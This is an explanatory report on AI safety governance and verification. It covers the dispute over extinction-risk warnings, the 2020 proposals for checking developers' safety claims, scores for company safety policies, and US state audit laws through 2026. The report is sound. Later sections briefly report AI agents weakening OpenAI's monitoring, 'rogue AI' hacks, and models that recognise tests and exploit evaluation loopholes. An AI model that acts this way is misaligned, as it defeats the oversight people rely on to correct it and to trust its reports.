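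They expected four benefits. The public would be less confused, and policymakers would get a single proposal from a united group of experts. Rules would last longer because they would work whether or not AI advances. Regulators could also apply what they learned in one field, such as healthcare, to similar problems in another.

Their argument assumes that a united community has more influence than a divided one, which they support with three historical cases. In the early 2000s, a public quarrel among nanotechnologists reduced their field to a caricature. By contrast, biologists agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These chosen cases illustrate the assumption without establishing it, particularly since the treaty also depended on what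 the United States and the Soviet Union wanted.

Stix and Maas warned that an agreement may be brittle because nobody has worked out when it should end. For example, both groups might support delaying the release of a language model, one because it fears disinformation and the other because it opposes the open development of powerful AI. If someone then invents a reliable way to detect machine-written text, the first group may want to lift the restriction just as the second wants to tighten it. An early agreement can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The groups may also agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore wanted agreements to name concrete actions, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests. This is good advice, though it will probably make agreements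 harder to reach.

### The charge of distraction

Some critics think this kind of cooperation concedes too much. They argue that warnings about extinction take attention and money from people whom AI already harms, and benefit the companies responsible. A company that warns of an all-powerful machine makes its technology sound impressive to investors, and it doesn't have to spend anything now on a danger that lies in the future.

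Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), has called warnings of AI catastrophe a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Gebru and others who wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the dangers of language models, responded in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the focus on long-term risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". DAIR's Dylan Baker called a later warning about extinction "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's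 *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also criticise the origins of these ideas. In the paper presented on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the drive to build AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for these ideologies, the first of which is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questioned whether the label explains anything. Even if the history is right, it cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous. It is more relevant to whose priorities should guide research.

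Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested the distraction argument one premise at a time in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Prunkl was a co-author, and Risto Uuk worked at the Future of Life Institute, so the group was not neutral. They listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who favour self-regulation, companies steering public debate towards the future, and laws aimed at future systems.

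They found little evidence for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

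The point about investment is convincing, but the one about laws is weaker. California's record shows that politicians can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not whether they would have done more without that talk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, since the two views can support different measures. For instance, removing biased material from training data may be a priority on one view and ineffective on the other.

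Price replied to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk. Dismissing the risk of extinction would therefore require extreme confidence that it won't happen. This is a strong argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't show how much money to take from other work.

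### What the experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

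Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. The p-values are adjusted for the large number of tests, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

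| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
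| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, and its published figures imply that any fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

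The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They provide little evidence about funding or legislation, because participants can rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a foundation has a fixed budget and a parliament has limited time. The experiments also did not test years of repeated coverage or its effect on officials and funders.

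Futurists may need the presentists' issues to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they know the problem well but also have a stake in the answer. Using present harms mainly to recruit people for another cause could also confirm the critics' suspicions.

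The dispute was still unresolved in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are the critics' main concerns.

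The two groups cooperate in Cambridge's Global Politics of AI project, but a shared project at one university is weak evidence about two international movements. A joint campaign for a specific law would be a better test, especially if each side kept supporting the law after getting what it wanted.

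## How can outsiders check what an AI developer says about safety?

A company's promise to develop AI safely is of little use if outsiders cannot tell whether the company keeps it. By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI. The principles had no legal force, and it was often unclear what an engineer should do to follow them. Outsiders also saw too little of the developers' work to notice when a company broke its principles, and critics began to speak of "ethics washing".

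Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, described ten mechanisms that would help outsiders check developers' claims about safety. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and technical standards rather than on a manufacturer's publicity. In CSER's announcement of the report, Haydn Belfield argued that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but did not know what concrete steps to take. If he was right, a list of practical methods would solve much of the problem, but if companies benefit from vague promises, someone will have to make them use those methods.

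The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Besides Avin and Belfield, its lead authors were Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang, who did some of the work at OpenAI. Ten of the 59 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, so the company helped choose how claims like its own should be checked. Its staff knew what a developer could realistically disclose. Their involvement may also help explain why most of the ten recommendations are for research, pilots and sharing, and none is for a new law. The group acknowledged other gaps, including that fewer than a third of workshop participants were women.

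### Claims, evidence and trust

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be shown false, for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. Such a claim does not need the mathematical proof that computer scientists call "formal verification", which shows that a program has some property. In 2020, formal verification methods could not handle machine-learning models of realistic size. The group's examples of developers' claims range from following a stated data policy, which an outsider could check, to "we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", which is far harder to test.

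Their account of evidence comes from a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which the aviation, nuclear and defence industries use to justify the safety of their systems. A claim is an assertion about a property of a system, and a large claim usually depends on several smaller ones. An assertion without justification is an assumption. Evidence may come from the design, tests, past experience or formal analysis, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

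Suppose a company claims that its chatbot will not help an amateur hack a bank. Its evidence is that the chatbot refused 1,000 such requests, and its argument is that those requests resemble what a real criminal would type. The test records could be accurate and the claim still false if real criminals phrase their requests differently. An outsider therefore has to examine the argument as well as the records.

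Trust here means only confidence, based on evidence, that another party's claims are reliable. A developer is trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough evidence for that confidence. By this definition, a company could build surveillance tools for a dictator and still count as trustworthy if it documented everything it did. Brundage and colleagues accepted that a developer's values and its treatment of the people it affects also matter, and they presented verifiable claims as only one part of responsible development.

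They also thought verifiable claims could reduce the pressure to do less safety work. A company that cannot tell whether its rival spent three months on safety tests has a reason to shorten its own tests.

### Institutional mechanisms

An audit is a structured check of an organisation's conduct against principles, regulations or norms. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines private information and reports whether the developer's statements about safety, security, privacy or fairness are accurate, without revealing the developer's trade secrets. Third-party auditing is the broadest of the ten mechanisms because an auditor can also judge how well a company has carried out the others.

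In 2020 there were no settled methods for auditing AI, and it was unclear who should pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force to study both problems. They considered private auditors, government bodies that could impose penalties, and internal audits with published results. They also described a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the level of safety it wants and private organisations compete to design and run the oversight. Competition might produce better methods, but an auditor that competes for developers' business has a reason to be lenient.

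A red team deliberately attacks a system or an organisation to find its weaknesses. This work can support a developer's claim to have looked seriously for ways its model could be misused. Few developers had the right expertise, and worries about security and intellectual property made it hard for rivals to work together. The group recommended that developers run red-team exercises and share their methods and tools. It also suggested a professional community of red-teamers from different companies, but warned that people who all use the same approach may miss the same flaws.

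Software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. Bias and safety bounties would extend these payments to AI, where academics and journalists have often found problems without reward. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues, for instance, discovered racial bias in an algorithm that affected the care of millions of patients. Brundage and colleagues recommended pilot schemes. Companies would first have to decide how much to pay for flaws of different severity, when to publish them, and what to do about a flaw that nobody can fix. One reported bias disproves a claim that a system has none, but an unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence for that claim because few people may have looked.

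Finally, developers can share incidents, meaning cases in which a system behaved in an undesired or unexpected way that caused or could have caused harm. Knowing about one company's incident helps outsiders ask better questions about another company's claims. However, everyone can learn from a reported incident, but only the company that reports it is embarrassed. The recommendation was that developers share more incidents, including through joint channels. One option was a neutral organisation that would collect reports in confidence and remove the names. Anonymity would probably bring in more reports, but a customer could not use an anonymous report to judge the company that filed it.

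### Software mechanisms

An audit trail is a log of the steps in a system's design, testing and operation, such as the record made by an aircraft's flight recorder. With a good audit trail, a regulator can trace how an accident happened, and an auditor can confirm that a test took place when the developer says it did. AI developers could already produce many of these records, such as logs of training runs and changes to code, but they had no standard for which ones to keep. Brundage and colleagues recommended that standards bodies work with universities and industry to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. They wanted the standards to be free to read, because existing ones often cost money.

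Interpretability research aims to explain how and why a model produces its outputs. It could support claims that tests alone cannot, such as that a lending model does not rely on an applicant's race even indirectly. Researchers did not agree on what interpretability means, and they had trouble judging whether an explanation was faithful to the model. Anyone who could already predict the model's behaviour in every case would not need the explanation. A clear but wrong explanation is worse than none because it creates unwarranted trust. The group recommended more interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing.

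Privacy-preserving machine learning is a set of techniques for training or using models without exposing people's data. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The finished model may still have memorised some of the data, so developers can add differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide each person's contribution.

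A survey on a sensitive question shows how the noise works. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer honestly, and on tails they flip again and let the second flip choose the answer. If a share *p* of respondents would honestly answer yes, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. A researcher who counts 40% can estimate that *p* is 30%, but cannot know whether any particular yes was honest.

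Neither technique stops a thief from taking the model itself. Encrypted computation gives more protection, because the model can train and run while encrypted, but it needs more computing and communication. In 2020 mainly large technology companies had the expertise to use these techniques, and researchers had no common way to compare them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers build and share tools and measure them against common standards.

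### Hardware mechanisms

A secure enclave is an isolated environment within a computer that protects a program and its data even if an attacker has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. In a process called remote attestation, a computer uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it is running, which someone elsewhere can check. A cloud customer could use this to confirm that the provider is running the advertised model and not a cheaper one.

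Using an enclave can have only a modest effect on training time and accuracy. In one test, a small image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes for each pass through its training data instead of 12.3, and its accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%. That test used an ordinary processor, but the largest models need specialised chips, which did not have enclaves in 2020. Designers would also have to pay for security features again with every new chip design. Brundage and colleagues recommended that industry and universities develop such features together.

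Precise measurements of compute, the amount of calculation a project uses, would support claims about how a company uses its resources. An auditor might find that a company has far more computing power than its declared projects need, and ask what the rest is used for. Researchers often published compute figures, but these were hard to compare because operations on 8-bit and 64-bit numbers need different hardware, and many projects start from a model whose training already used a lot of compute. The recommendation was that one or more AI labs should account for a single project's compute in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

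The tenth mechanism is computing support for academics, who have no financial stake in a developer's claims but often cannot afford to test them. With enough computing power, they could rebuild a system, examine a local copy more thoroughly than they could a remote one, or run automated searches for faults. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments to increase this funding substantially. To test a secret model, academics would also need the company to share the model or the details of how it was made.

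Governments could also use hardware to regulate AI, but the ten recommendations treat it mainly as a source of evidence.

### A developer's statement, part by part

Suppose a developer announces: "Before release we tested our model and found that it gives no serious help with cyberattacks. We trained it in a single run of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, without using private customer messages. It is safe." Each of these claims needs different evidence.

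| Claim | Mechanisms that supply evidence | What an outsider may still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took place before release | Audit trail, third-party audit | That the company kept records of unfavourable tests too |
| The model gives no serious help with cyberattacks | Red team, bounties, incident sharing, interpretability, academic computing | That it has no abilities the testers failed to draw out |
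| The released model is the one tested | Remote attestation, third-party audit | That later changes to filters or tools did not matter |
| Training took 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Compute measurement, audit trail | That the logs are complete |
| The training data held no private customer messages | Audit trail, privacy-preserving techniques | That the company knows where all its data came from |
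| There was only one run | Compute measurement across the whole company | That the company has no hidden hardware |
| The model is safe | None directly | The judgement that the evidence is enough |

An auditor can check the size of the training run with simple arithmetic. Say the records show 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed. Multiplying gives 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which matches the claim. If purchase records show that the company owns 25,000 such chips, the other 15,000 could have done one and a half times as much work in that time. The auditor cannot tell from the arithmetic whether, for example, those chips served customers or trained a second model.

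How much of the table an auditor can fill in depends on the depth of the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a successor to the 2020 report with three Cambridge co-authors, proposed four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor mostly sends queries to the model and relies heavily on what the company says. This can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests.
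- Level 2 takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one in use. This can reveal carelessness and selective reporting.
- Level 3 lasts for years, with full access and continuous monitoring. This can reveal most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs.
- Level 4 assumes that the company may be trying to deceive the auditor. This can reveal even fairly small hidden runs.

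They estimated very roughly that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible. Some of the technology exists. A pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure enclaves on specialised NVIDIA chips, though only for small systems not in commercial use. With the methods of early 2026, an auditor could check much of what our developer said about its tests but would have to trust its claim that there was no other training run.

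The public cares most about the last claim, that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues conceded in 2020 that narrow claims are easier to verify than general ones, and that general claims tend to matter more to society. A developer can support a general claim with many narrow ones, as the operator of a nuclear power plant does, but someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What the *Science* article changed

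Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, summarised and updated the report for a wider scientific audience. They kept seven mechanisms and grouped them by who does the work. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving techniques improve what a developer does internally. Audits, bounties and incident sharing encourage outsiders to evaluate the developer and tell users what they find. This grouping is more useful than the report's division into institutions, software and hardware because it makes it easy to see that a company could adopt all four internal practices and leave the public no better informed.

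The article also distinguishes trust in a machine, which depends mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people, which also depends on integrity and good motives. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that their mechanisms mostly do not address motives.

Avin and colleagues were firmer about audits in 2021 than the larger group had been in 2020. The 2020 report relied on reputation and outside scrutiny to keep auditors honest, and suggested that licences might help. Avin and colleagues wrote that an audit can add to trust only if people trust the auditor and failing the audit has real consequences for the developer. Auditors would also need protection when they raise concerns.

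Third parties have a legal advantage as well. US courts have consistently refused to accept safety as a defence for agreements that restrict competition, as the 2020 report warned, so rival developers must be careful when they cooperate on safety. Avin and colleagues argued that an independent auditor avoids several of these problems because the developers need not share information with one another. They also pointed out that the European Commission's proposed AI law included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors, so three of the seven mechanisms already had a possible route into law.

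The article drops all three hardware mechanisms without explanation. This is a serious loss for checking the developer's statement above, because without a measurement of compute, an auditor has few independent ways to notice a training run missing from the company's records.

### Chosen claims and weak audits

A company can pass an honest check by choosing a claim it knows to be true. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, gave the example of Clearview AI. The company claimed that its facial recognition was 100% accurate for every demographic group, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if that figure were right, it would not address the legal challenges in California, Illinois and the European Union over how the company obtained its pictures of faces.

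The same thing can happen by accident. A developer usually has many versions of its models, including some for internal use or particular customers, and an audit of the safest version may miss a riskier one. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company and judge it against outside standards as well as its own claims. This answers much of the objection, because the developer no longer decides everything the audit checks, but it depends on someone writing good standards.

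In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed the people and organisations that audit algorithms. They found that standards were missing and that the word "audit" was so poorly defined that a company's claim to have had one was hard to verify. This is a problem for the 2020 report, which proposed audits as its main remedy for unverifiable claims. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended requiring independent audits against clear standards and publishing the key findings.

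Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they audit. Raji and colleagues found that in other fields companies had selected, paid or employed their own auditors, and had used non-disclosure agreements to keep the results secret. Financial auditing has stricter professional rules, yet auditors failed to prevent the collapses of Enron and Wirecard. For AI, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional audit firms, standards bodies and venture capital will shape what auditing becomes in practice, whatever lawmakers intended. The 2020 group noticed the question of who should pay but left it to the proposed task force. That now looks like a significant gap, because who pays an auditor affects how far anyone can rely on its findings.

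An independent auditor with "black-box" access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this can mislead, because nobody can try every possible input, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. They wanted auditors to also see the model's internal workings and documents about its training and use.

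*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets the auditor observe what the system actually does, which may differ from what documents describe. The two positions are compatible. Queries are good evidence of how a model behaves in the cases tested, but a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability needs deeper access.

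Brundage and colleagues conceded that consumers may not demand evidence for developers' safety claims even when it is available, just as people who care about privacy go on using convenient services that invade it. Proving a claim false may also change nothing, because the people most harmed by AI often lack the political power to resist it. The group concluded that regulation would be necessary to make developers provide evidence for their important claims, yet developers could mostly ignore the group's own ten recommendations.

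Brundage has since left OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of the most advanced AI (Fortune, 2026). *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), an interview with the legal website Lawfare, discusses the weaknesses of two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to the comparison in *Frontier AI Auditing*, these laws cover information security fully but deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour only in part. They leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, so a developer could comply with both without making any claim about those harms for an outsider to check.

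## Do AI companies now submit to such checks?

AI companies publish more about safety than they did in 2020, and a few have given outsiders deep access to their systems. Most of this is still voluntary. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028.

### How the 2023 safety policies scored

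Leading AI companies released their safety policies on 27 October 2023 at the request of the Technology Secretary, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published 42 recommended practices in nine categories the same day. Just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues from Cambridge and elsewhere made an early comparison of the policies with these practices. Their paper, *Do companies' AI Safety Policies meet government best practice?* (2023), is on CFI's website.

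Fifteen people, including specialists in AI regulation, forecasting and language model security, scored six companies. A company received 2 points for each practice it clearly met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every score.

| Company | Share of points | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
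| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published policy on responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy still in progress |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights, prevention of misuse |

Only Anthropic had published a responsible capability scaling policy, which states what dangerous abilities would lead a company to add safeguards or stop development. No company invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none had prepared adequately to withdraw a model after serious misuse. All six companies followed the practice of conducting safety research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues took this as a sign that the government had worded the practice too vaguely.

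A company could get Anthropic's score of 82%, or about 69 points, by clearly meeting only 27 of the 42 practices and possibly meeting the rest. The scores are based on documents, not conduct. Amazon's short answer probably lowered its score, whatever its engineers were doing, and Anthropic seems to have misunderstood a question about training data. Meta's low score partly reflects its choice to release model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a developer cannot easily monitor how people use weights it has released. The assessment was a rapid review and includes no replies from the companies, though its scoring sheet was public, so anyone could change a score and see the effect.

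In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, approved of most of the requests on the government's list but objected that they left out independent risk assessment. A company could therefore have scored 100% without any outsider confirming that its policy worked.

### What developers publish about their agents

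*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 commercial AI agents by the end of 2025. Leon Staufer led the work while studying for an MPhil at Cambridge's CFI, according to the university's article *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. His eight co-authors were at other institutions. Cambridge did not create the Index, as an earlier team had produced the first edition.

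The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that were open to the public and could take at least three actions in a row without help. Each product also had to be popular or come from a major developer. The final sample had 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms for automating office work. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from its price to the ways a user can stop it.

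Eight of the 45 fields were about safety, giving 240 safety entries across the whole sample. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%. The share without information was 66% for office platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Only four agents had a system card, a formal report on safety and testing, for the agent itself. Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and only three agents had documented testing by a third party. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

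An empty field does not prove that a developer skipped a test. The researchers ran no tests themselves, and a company may show its results to business customers in confidence. The researchers also left out information about the underlying language model, which some developers document in detail. This choice is reasonable, because an agent's tools and permissions can make a harmless model dangerous, but it leaves more fields empty than if model reports counted. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

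Staufer told the University of Cambridge that developers were much more forthcoming about capabilities than about safety. The Index supports a milder version of this claim. Nine agents had published capability benchmark scores and at most five had published internal safety results, so most developers published neither.

### Checks that companies accept by choice

Scaling policies have spread since 2023. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated such frameworks during 2025, but found that most risk management was still voluntary. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework, though the company can change the framework.

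Some developers have gone further and let outsiders examine their internal systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared models and non-public information with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October 2026 METR also published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, for which two outside researchers had deep access to the company's monitoring for three weeks. These reviews show that a developer can give outsiders such access without publishing its secrets, but the developer still decides whether to take part and for how long.

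Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, wants such access to become routine. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits even where the law doesn't require them. Insurers have a good reason to, since they pay when something goes wrong, but that reason doesn't apply to harms for which nobody can make the developer pay.

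Payments for finding ordinary security flaws have become common. Eighteen of the 30 agents in Staufer's sample had a bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Such programmes do not necessarily cover the bias and unsafe behaviour discussed in the 2020 report.

Companies have also begun to publish reports of incidents. OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's account of its model's actions on real websites are the kind of disclosure that the 2020 group recommended. But companies that report voluntarily also choose when to report, and the Australian government waited about three months to hear of the Medicare breach.

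### What the law requires, and what anyone enforces

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report the most serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, and gives government bodies powers to check what they say. The report concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

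SB 53 does not require an audit, but Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, does. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models pass a threshold of training compute. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict viewing to its own premises and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

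These rules address several of the old objections to audits by preventing a developer from directly rewarding a favourable result or keeping the whole report secret. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient.

A more serious limit is that the Illinois audit covers only compliance with the Act, which mainly requires a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a company whose thresholds were too high, much as Clearview AI could choose a flattering claim about accuracy. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

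The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Skadden. In the Illinois Act the term covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, that causes death or injury
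- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, the Medicare breach probably would not have counted, because its direct effects were minor. The two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring come closer, but lawyers could argue for a long time over whether they materially increased catastrophic risk. Similarly, California's SB 53 did not cover an OpenAI hack in 2026, as *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported. State senator Scott Wiener called that a mistake.

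Such gaps have led to more proposals. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors. One requires a state agency to arrange working groups on auditing standards, and the other creates a register and bans anyone not on it from selling or conducting AI audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Neither law requires developers to be audited. A week later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, and on 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

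The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. In many cases, the Code calls for independent outside evaluation. The Act as passed in 2024 allowed the Commission to fine these developers from August 2026.

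The Illinois Act can't be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit rule covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a company's revenue. Bad publicity may matter more than the fine. The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws, so a federal law might override them before the first audit.

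### The ten mechanisms in late 2026

The mechanisms proposed in 2020 have advanced unevenly. Companies regularly use interpretability research and bounties, which they can adopt on their own. Anthropic now builds some of its model monitors on interpretability tools, although Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Secure hardware for the largest models is still at an early stage.

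Academics depend on public money for computing. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of a shared national resource for AI researchers in January 2024, and SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster in California. Both are in line with the 2020 recommendation, but neither gives academics access to a company's secret model.

| Mechanism | Position in late 2026 | Basis | Source |
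|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Voluntary until then | Levi and colleagues |
| Red teams | Outsiders have tested OpenAI's internal monitoring | Voluntary | METR (October 2026) |
| Bounties | 18 of 30 agents have a bounty or reporting channel, mainly for security flaws | Voluntary | Staufer and colleagues |
| Incident sharing | Grave incidents go to state officials; companies choose whether to publish others | Law in part | Levi and colleagues |
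| Audit trails | 10 of 30 agents give a detailed record of their actions | Voluntary | Staufer and colleagues |
| Interpretability | In use in some of Anthropic's monitors | Voluntary | Lindsey (December 2026) |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Data-security certificates are common, but do not show that training protected privacy | Voluntary | Staufer and colleagues |
| Secure hardware | Pilot with small systems | Voluntary | Brundage and colleagues |
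| Compute measurement | Developers must count training operations to know whether state laws apply | Law, indirectly | Levi and colleagues |
| Academic computing | National pilot in the United States since 2024 | Public funding | National Science Foundation |

### Claims that outsiders still cannot check

Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability have become harder to check in one respect. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Giving auditors more access helps only if their methods keep up, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

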